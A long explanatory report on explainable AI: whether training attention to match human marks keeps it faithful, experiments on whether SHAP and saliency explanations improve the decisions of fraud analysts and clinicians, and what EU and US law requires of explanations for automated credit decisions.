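If disagreement with human judgement is a sign of trouble, developers may be tempted to train the model's attention to match it. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) studied the effects of this training in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, using a recurrent network that predicted how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the word "hurt" decides the answer, but without this training the network's attention fell on "Medicare".

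They therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × distance between the model's attention and the marked words

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The distance is zero if the attention is spread evenly over the words that people marked. The penalty worked in the sense that it made the network more accurate. On news sentences from a collection known as MPQA, accuracy in telling positive, neutral and negative attitudes apart rose from 62.4% to 68.7%.

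Training the attention also made the maps more convincing. Zhong and colleagues collected about 700 comparisons from non-expert workers on a crowdsourcing site. They preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, and the remaining 47.3% were draws. All the comparisons used sentences that both networks had classified correctly.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked one word at a time to find the word whose removal lowered the network's confidence most, then went down the attention ranking until they reached it. On MPQA, this took an average of 17 words, and the words ranked above the most influential one held 69% of the attention. A random ranking would be expected to place 50% above it. The trained attention therefore matched human marks more closely but was worse than random at identifying what the network used. A buyer would see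 a higher accuracy score and maps that people preferred, with no sign that the maps were wrong.

The results were different on the second dataset, which contains sentences in which one thing helps or harms another. For correct predictions, finding the most influential word took an average of 8.5 words before training and 2.0 afterwards. Training on only 100 marked sentences brought the average down to 2.1. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marks explains the difference between the datasets. People had marked fewer than two words per sentence in this dataset but more than four in MPQA, where the marks included words the network didn't need to use.

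Newer evidence from images is more favourable. Hundal and colleagues trained six image networks with outlines of the relevant object. During training, their method computes a Grad-CAM map, averages its brightness inside the outline (α) and outside it (β), and adds λ(β − α) to the usual loss. This rewards the network for maps that are bright inside the outline and dark outside. They call this brightness attention, but it comes from Grad-CAM, not a transformer's attention weights.

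The datasets were breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. The researchers also trained the same networks with rough regions from a general image-and-text model instead of precise outlines. On the ultrasound scans, the maps' average IoU with the precise outlines was 34% to 43% for networks trained with those outlines and 2% to 3% for networks trained with the rough regions. The maps also became more faithful. Across all networks and datasets, the area under the deletion curve was 39% lower and the area under the insertion curve was 35% higher.

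This is strong evidence that agreement and faithfulness can improve together. The training objective rewarded only agreement, so it did not guarantee the deletion result. Precise outlines may have helped for the same reason that short marks did in the text study. But the deletion results combine ultrasound scans with pictures of pets and flowers, so a hospital would want separate results for its own images.

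The same experiment also shows that agreement can differ greatly without a difference in accuracy. One of the networks, Swin, classified 85.5% of ultrasound scans correctly under both kinds of training, but its IoU with the outlines was 38% in one case and 3% in the other. A radiologist would have strongly preferred the version with the higher IoU, though it was no more accurate. That version might still be more reliable on scans from another hospital, but Hundal and colleagues tested it on held-out images from the same collections.

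When developers train a model to match human marks, a high match mainly shows that the training worked. This also applies to GazeX, a model that Lee and colleagues trained on radiologists' gaze. Its inspection paths and marked regions may be helpful because doctors can check them against the image. But a path that resembles a radiologist's is not independent evidence that the model reasons like one.

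### A bank's document classifier

Developers can also build agreement into the data unintentionally. Stenhammar and Alavala (2026), in *Explainable AI for Automatic Document Classification in Regulated Finance*, worked with Norion Bank on a transformer that sorts documents by sensitivity into Public, Internal, Confidential and Strictly Confidential. Employees usually do this by hand and often fall back on a default label. Labelling a document too low may expose customer data, while labelling it too high makes it harder to share.

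This small study is a master's thesis by two students at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. It uses attention and integrated gradients, not SHAP, to explain the classifier. It examines whether the highlighted words match meaningful signs of a document's sensitivity, and whether such explanations could support transparency and audits.

Real bank documents were too sensitive to use, so the data came from templates with a restricted vocabulary and fixed patterns for each kind of document. The training and test documents differed but came from the same templates. Stenhammar and Alavala conclude that the classifier learned the patterns of sensitivity within this controlled dataset and that its explanations were interpretable. They warn that the results may not carry over to real documents.

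The templates weaken the evidence from the explanations as much as the evidence from the accuracy. Suppose every Strictly Confidential template mentions an "acquisition target" and has "Board Committee" in its heading. Both phrases fit the bank's policy, so a compliance officer would approve of either one as a reason for the label. But a classifier that relied on the heading would label a press release about new Board Committee members Strictly Confidential, and would fail to label an acquisition plan emailed without a heading.

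Comparing two explanation methods helps only a little here. For the same document, attention might highlight "Board Committee" and integrated gradients might highlight "acquisition target". Both phrases would match the policy, but at least one would not be the main reason for the decision. Low overlap between methods is therefore a warning sign even when both fit the policy well.

The officer's independence also matters. People who wrote the templates are likely to recognise their own choices in the highlighted words. Someone who knows the policy but has not seen the templates could give a more informative opinion, especially on documents from outside the dataset. The thesis includes tests on external documents and a search for shortcuts, and calls for further evaluation on independent data. A bank should run those tests before anyone judges whether the highlighted words look right.

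### How far agreement should change a bank's mind

A short calculation with invented figures shows how much weight approval deserves. Suppose a bank believes, from its other tests, that there is a 0.70 probability that its classifier is sound, meaning that it relies on valid reasons. Experts then look at the explanations. They would approve with a probability of 0.80 if the classifier is sound, and 0.60 if it is not, because many shortcuts look respectable and some explanations are unfaithful. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the classifier is sound once they have approved:

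(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.56 / 0.74 = 0.76

Approval raises the bank's confidence by six percentage points. If the experts object, the probability falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.12) = 0.54, a drop of 16 points. With these figures, an objection is much more informative than approval.

The figure that matters most is how often experts would approve of an unsound classifier. The table keeps the other two figures fixed.

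| Probability of approval if unsound | Sound, after approval | Sound, after objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The first row applies to an explanation that highlights the expected words whatever the classifier does, so the bank learns nothing from an expert's approval. The last row applies to a faithful explanation of a classifier whose likely shortcuts are all easy to see, such as reliance on the word "portable". A bank can estimate this probability by training a few classifiers with planted shortcuts and showing their explanations to experts who do not know which classifiers are faulty.

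Showing the experts more cases helps less when all the cases come from the same classifier, because a shortcut that looks reasonable in one letter will usually look reasonable in the others. Ten approvals in a row would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.98 if each were independent evidence, but here the increase is smaller.

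## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Loan officers and doctors see explanations of a classifier's predictions while they decide individual cases. An explanation might help them catch the classifier's mistakes, or it might only make them more comfortable following it. Asking them which it does is unreliable, because people can feel better informed without making better decisions. Finding out requires an experiment that compares decisions made with and without explanations.

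### What a trial has to compare

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, a study needs a comparison group that sees the classifier's prediction without the explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises a study that lacked this group. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with a system that displayed a predicted risk and SHAP values than with their own judgement alone, but the prediction could account for the whole gain. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model alone ranked the patients better (AUC 0.81) than the doctors did with the system (0.78) or without it (0.66).

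Researchers also need to assign cases or people to the groups at random, because otherwise the cases with explanations might simply be easier. And the trial must include cases that the classifier gets wrong. In an invented example, a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a classifier that is right in 80 of them:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the classifier when it is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 | 76 |
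| Follows the classifier when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 | 90 |

Explanation A makes the officer follow the classifier more often whether it is right or wrong, and she makes one more mistake overall. This is *automation bias*, following a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Explanation B increases her *warranted reliance*, because she follows the classifier more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A questionnaire about trust could give the same result for both explanations. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, define trust calibration as the balance between people's trust and how trustworthy the system is. They consider an exact match practically impossible to verify, and instead test whether people trust better models more than worse ones.

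Explanations A and B would appear equally good in a trial limited to the 80 correct predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants likewise saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

Studies need to measure accuracy, time, confidence and clarity separately because one can rise while another falls. It also helps to include a placebo explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors and contributions in an explanation, and experts checked that the shuffled versions were not plausible by accident. The researchers then showed these faulty explanations to clinicians in ten cases without telling them. If a faulty explanation changes decisions as much as a real one, the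 content of the real one is not causing the change.

### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Two experiments tested the same three professional fraud analysts on real orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model, a large collection of decision trees, automatically approves orders with low risk scores and rejects those with high ones. The analysts decide most of the cases in between. In the experiments, they saw the order details alone first, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six factors, coloured red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

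Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the original experiment (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) with 200 or 300 orders per condition, half of them fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with 500 new orders per condition and the real fraud rate of 15%. They also let the analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and added two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

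| Shown to the analysts | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds | 2022: correct | 2022: seconds | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 10.0% |
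| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.7% |

(TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for tree models. The 2022 times include a ten-minute penalty for each order passed to a senior analyst.)

Jesus and colleagues report that no explanation method differed significantly from the model's score alone, and the analysts did best without the model. A vendor could still quote the 2021 figures as evidence that SHAP raised accuracy from 51% to 60%, and Amarasinghe and colleagues wrongly describe that gain as statistically significant. The artificial fraud rate may also have distorted the results. The analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds, which lowers accuracy much more when half of all orders are fraudulent than when 15% are.

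At the real fraud rate, the model's score raised the analysts' accuracy and cut their average time by 28 seconds, partly because they passed on fewer orders. Explanations brought no significant improvement beyond that, and both SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time and beat every row in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated

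revenue lost = cost of the wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

The researchers assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80, because the customer may not pay another way or shop there again. LIME had the highest accuracy but the worst result by this measure, though the differences between showing explanations and showing the score alone were not significant.

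The experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the drop in the share of frauds caught, from 49.3% to 38.4% with SHAP, amounts to about eight orders. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

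The explanations most clearly affected the analysts' reported confidence and their ratings of the information. With the score alone, the analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time, compared with 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. The analysts also rated the information more highly with real explanations and much lower with placebos, even though the order details were the same. But they made decisions of about the same quality with real explanations as with placebos, so their approval of an explanation was a poor guide to its usefulness.

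### Eight versions of SHAP

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published a larger experiment, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. It compared the eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, German loans, home equity credit, income and card fraud. The predictions came from logistic regression or boosted trees.

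Participants saw a risk score, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw data. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Each participant reviewed cases under different conditions, including one without an explanation, in random order. The interface stayed the same, so differences between the conditions came from the content of the explanations.

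The researchers report odds ratios, adjusted for factors such as the dataset, the participant's experience and the model's uncertainty. For accuracy and confidence, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation.

| How SHAP fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
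| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal sampling, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Generated counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the explanation versions changed accuracy significantly. Confidence rose most with the average, conditional sampling and counterfactual cases. For someone who would report strong confidence in half of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. Confidence didn't depend on clarity alone, since people found the version based on real cases with chosen scores more confusing than average but were still more confident with it than with no explanation.

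The experiment did not detect an effect on accuracy, but it was too imprecise to rule out one large enough to matter to a bank. The version with the best accuracy has an odds ratio of 1.19, and its standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.74. If people were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, their accuracy with this version could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 87%, which ranges from a four-point loss to a seven-point gain.

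Standard quality scores did not predict which explanations people found clear or which made them confident. The version that fills in zeros had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features, which many researchers expect to be easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. These results are a good reason not to substitute a deletion test for a trial with people, but they don't count against the test as a measure of faithfulness.

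Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say their results reveal a serious risk of automation bias. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but their analysis doesn't show that explanations made people follow wrong scores more often. People were much less accurate when the model's error was larger (odds ratio 0.19). This could be because they followed the model's wrong scores, or because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

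Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and on four of the five datasets, fewer than one participant in seven claimed to know the subject. Most of the authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. The findings wouldn't help sell explanations, which makes bias in their favour less likely. But Feedzai staff also helped run both of the earlier experiments with fraud analysts, so the three studies don't independently confirm each other. The 2026 study used tabular data in a controlled setting and didn't measure how people's use of explanations changes over months at work.

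### When the model is wrong

Bansal and colleagues tested reliance directly. They noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI alone would have done even better, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to defer to the AI. They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people could not improve much by simply agreeing with it.

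The 1,626 participants were crowd workers who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned a bonus for beating the AI.

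On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as explanation A does for the loan officer.

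One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand for some of the reviews, and participants did no better with these than with highlights from LIME, so poor explanations were not the whole problem. The logic questions used arguments based on a test preparation book, with a supporting argument written for each wrong answer that needed one. A well-written argument can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

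Doctors might be harder to mislead than crowd workers reading beer reviews. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without image-based explanations. They also showed each clinician some predictions from a model they had deliberately biased.

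Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Healthcare Dive reported the changes from that baseline:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, which was not a significant improvement. This is a strong test of whether experts will notice a shortcut, because the explanations marked features that should have looked wrong. These included low bone density, which is no reason to diagnose pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

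The radiologists who noticed that a classifier relied on chest tubes had looked at many maps from the same model and discussed them afterwards. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw three cases from the biased model while trying to diagnose the patients. An expert auditing a model may therefore find a shortcut that they would miss during a shift, so the heatmap in a doctor's daily software cannot replace an audit.

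Neurosurgeons also gained little from explanations in an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not significant. They saw the three conditions in sequence, so part of any gain may have come from rereading the scans. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted Grad-CAM maps, but it did not test whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

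### SHAP values rewritten as prose

People without statistical training find bar charts of SHAP values hard to read, so developers have begun using language models to turn the values into ordinary sentences. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether these texts help with decisions. The texts explained a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. In earlier automated grading, texts of this kind had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

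In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both old models by 2026, wrote the explanations and then took the place of human readers, making all 2,730 judgements across five tasks. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task. Lukassen and colleagues also report that the explanations raised the models' stated confidence, which they attribute to the presence of text rather than its content, based on a control with placebo text. The task closest to a real danger was flagging forecasts based on unusual inputs, and the models were less likely to flag these when given an explanation.

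In the first task, the judges estimated how far each forecast was from the true figure by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. But the errors of 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in the same range, so always choosing that range would have been right 48% of the time. Because the judges did worse than this simple rule, the task is a weak test of whether prose can help. Their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5 with the prose, but the increase was not significant. Most of the rise in confidence on this task had come earlier, when they received the SHAP values and the error statistics together.

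These results are a reason to test such texts before using them, but they aren't evidence about how people respond. Fluent text may sway a language model more or less easily than a loan officer, who also has experience and other documents to draw on.

### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most clearly when the advice was right. The strep throat study included only correct advice, and the same pattern appeared in Bansal's experiment on beer reviews and logic questions. Explanations could therefore help when people are too reluctant to follow an accurate model. But a hospital would need to know that the model is accurate on its own patients, because persuading people to follow it does harm when it is wrong.

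Explanations can also help people reject wrong advice if they could easily recognise the mistake themselves. On book reviews, highlighting words that supported the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely less on the AI. A fraud analyst often can't spot mistakes so easily, because the truth about an order may emerge only weeks later, if a cardholder disputes the charge.

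Another approach, tested by Bansal and colleagues, is to highlight evidence for the AI's answer when its confidence is high, and for both that answer and an alternative when its confidence is low. People agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, which is a step towards warranted reliance. However, overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because rejecting the AI's answer helps only if the person can find the right one. On the logic questions, someone who rejected a wrong answer still had three others to choose from.

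An explanation may also add little if the model relies on the same signals as the expert. Amarasinghe and colleagues think this may explain why their analysts worked faster with the score but did not reduce the revenue lost. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said explanations had helped them decide where to look. They wanted the software to bring those parts of the order forward so they would not have to scan the whole page. They also wanted it to show how the highlighted factors compared with the company's past decisions. These ideas came from three people, and the experiment did not test them.

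## What the law asks of an explanation

The analysts and doctors in those trials used explanations to make decisions about other people. Most legal duties to explain are owed to the person the decision is about, such as an applicant who has been refused and wants to know whether she can object.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consumer credit directive and AI Act, and the US rules on credit refusals, do not mention SHAP or attention maps. None of them requires an explanation to agree with human judgement. The clearest of these rules require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually produced the result. The EU rules also require that an ordinary customer be able to understand those reasons.

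### Who owes the explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

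The company that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the loan. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had asked SCHUFA to give her information about her score and to erase it. Banks made the lending decisions, but a German court had found that they almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

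The CJEU held that when a credit agency's score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation if it had not refused anyone, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency reached the score.

The ruling puts the duty on the company that can run the model. This matters for SHAP because a bank that feeds a purchased score into its own classifier could report only something like "external credit score: +20 points". That figure may be faithful to the bank's model, but it doesn't explain to the applicant why the external score was low.

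The case involved two companies, so it gives less guidance on a bank whose loan officers review its own model's refusals. But the court relied on how strongly the score determined the outcome, so a bank whose officers confirm almost every automated refusal would be unwise to assume that their review takes its decisions outside Article 22.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the most detailed ruling on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

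An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that the company owed her a great deal more:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

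The CJEU confirmed that people in her position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result. Even if its model is complicated, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula alone does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step.

The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, so the word "actually" is important. A plausible account of a calculation that nobody used would not meet the standard. If the Austrian court established that the real profile differed from what the company had told her, the company would have to explain how it had reached the real one.

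Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this objection must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. It also found that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A lender therefore cannot refuse all explanation on the grounds that its vendor keeps the code secret.

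### Would SHAP values meet that standard?

The court suggested one form of explanation that the Austrian court could find sufficiently transparent, which was to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a SHAP value.

The bank could tell the nurse who applied for a loan at three in the morning, "If you had applied during the day, your risk score would have been 0.16 instead of 0.31, and we would have approved the loan." She could understand this without knowing anything about the model, and an expert could check it by running the model again.

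The same form of words would show that the explanation about her debts is false. Without the 0.02 they added, her score would be 0.29, still well above the bank's limit of 0.20. The bank could truthfully tell her that her debts were high relative to her income, but not that lower debts would have changed the result.

SHAP values can supply part of what the court requires. They show which of the applicant's data affected the score, and by how much relative to a comparison group, and the bank can list the largest effects in a few lines. But they do not show what a change would have done. For the applicant with high debts and a late payment, the SHAP value for her debts was 20 points, but clearing them would have lowered her risk by 30. A lender that wants to follow the court's hint has to enter the changed data and run the model again.

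An attention map would be a much weaker explanation. Most credit models have no attention weights. Where a company does use a transformer, for example to sort written insurance claims, the map does not show whether a highlighted word counted for or against the customer, or whether the outcome would have been different without it. A highlighted copy of her claim would probably not be enough on its own to describe the procedure and principles applied to it.

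The duty also applies to models that people can read directly. A five-line scorecard may be simple enough to send to a customer with a short note, but an explainable boosting machine has dozens of curves, and sending her all of them would resemble sending the complex formula that the court found insufficient. Rudin's argument still partly holds, because a bank with a readable model can write its summary from the model itself and doesn't have to defend an approximation.

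### Loans to consumers in the EU

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new consumer credit directive, goes further for loans. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", so applicants have these rights even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

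The consumer can request human intervention from the lender, which includes three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
- the chance to give her own point of view;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision.

If the lender refuses her application, it must tell her without delay. It must also tell her, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision.

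SHAP values could help a lender describe what affected the assessment, but they don't describe the "risks involved" in the processing. Those risks would include how often the model is wrong about people like the applicant, which the lender can learn only from the model's error rates.

The directive also limits the reasons a lender may have. Under Article 18(3), the assessment must rest on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, or social networks as an external source.

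The nurse could argue that the hour when she filled in a form is not a financial circumstance. To make that argument, she needs an explanation that names the hour. If the bank tells her that her debts were the problem, she will probably check the figures, find them correct and give up. The explanation that a loan officer finds most natural would therefore hide the best legal objection to the refusal.

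These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, but only through national laws. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) describes the Irish regulations, which apply from that date and cover credit up to €100,000 with no lower limit. Bernitsas' *Greece's New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026) reports that the Greek law took effect on the same day. Germany passed its law in May 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) reports that the law adds rights to explanation and review for automated decisions.

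Other countries were late. The Dutch House of Representatives approved a bill on 6 October 2026, but it was still in the final stages at the end of that month, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026). In Portugal, ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* found no published draft with little time left. It added that a consumer cannot rely on the directive directly against a private lender, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it. The GDPR applies without a national law, so a Portuguese applicant would still have her rights against fully automated refusals.

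### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, with an explicit exception for detecting financial fraud. It also lists systems that help public authorities examine asylum applications.

Article 13 covers the developer's duties to the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must be able to interpret the output and use it properly, and the instructions must describe, where applicable, the features of the system that help to explain its output. A SHAP chart or a saliency map could be such a feature, but supplying one does not show that it is faithful or that it helps anyone.

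Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias. Bansal and colleagues found that some explanations made people follow wrong advice more often, so a bank cannot assume that showing SHAP values will help it comply.

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask an organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of a decision based on a listed system. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably matter less to refused borrowers than to people in areas without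 a rule like the consumer credit directive.

No attribution method can supply the first part. A heatmap might show an asylum seeker which passages in her file raised the predicted chance of rejection. But only the authority can tell her whether the official read the prediction before or after forming a view, and how often officials depart from the system's predictions, because these are facts about the office.

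The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Reason codes in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Most lenders use reason codes such as "too many recent applications for credit". According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

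The commentary puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. The reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. By the same rule, the nurse's notice would have to mention the time of her application.

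The lender need not describe in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant can therefore receive a true and lawful reason and still not know what to change.

To turn SHAP values into reason codes, a lender first calculates the values for the refused applicant. It discards factors that counted in her favour, combines inputs that describe the same thing, ranks the rest and prints the reason phrases for the highest-ranked factors. The result depends on the background data, because a SHAP value measures how much an input moves her score from the average for that comparison group.

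Suppose an invented scorecard adds up risk points and refuses anyone with 20 or more. For an applicant with 36 points, the lender could compare her with all applicants or with those it barely approved:

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, barely approved | SHAP value against all | SHAP value against barely approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Late payments | 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
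| Short credit history | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 18 |

When a rejected loan applicant is compared with all applicants, the top two reasons for her rejection are late payments and a short credit history. When she is compared with people who barely got a loan, the top two reasons are her debts and recent credit applications. The two notices would have no reason in common, although the model and her data are the same.

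A lender could make a good case that either notice is lawful. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons, without requiring any particular method. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In an additive model, a factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the average in the background data, so SHAP exactly reproduces either method if the lender uses the matching group as background data.

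The choice can still matter to her. Removing either pair of factors would bring her down to 18 points, just enough for approval. She might pay off her debts and stop applying for credit within a year, but only time will lengthen her credit history. The comparison with barely approved applicants would therefore give her more useful advice in this case. A lender could also try both comparisons and keep the list its staff find more convincing, and the applicant would have no way of knowing.

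The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the two it describes, but both of those rely on separate points for each factor. A boosted-tree model with interactions has no such points until a method like SHAP divides the score among the factors. The lender then has to defend that division as well as the comparison group.

Combining inputs can also change which reasons a lender gives for a refusal. If three inputs all describe debt and have SHAP values of 3 each, each ranks below a late payment with a value of 5. Together they total 9 and should be listed first. A lender that ranks every input separately could leave out the main reason, even if its SHAP values are exact.

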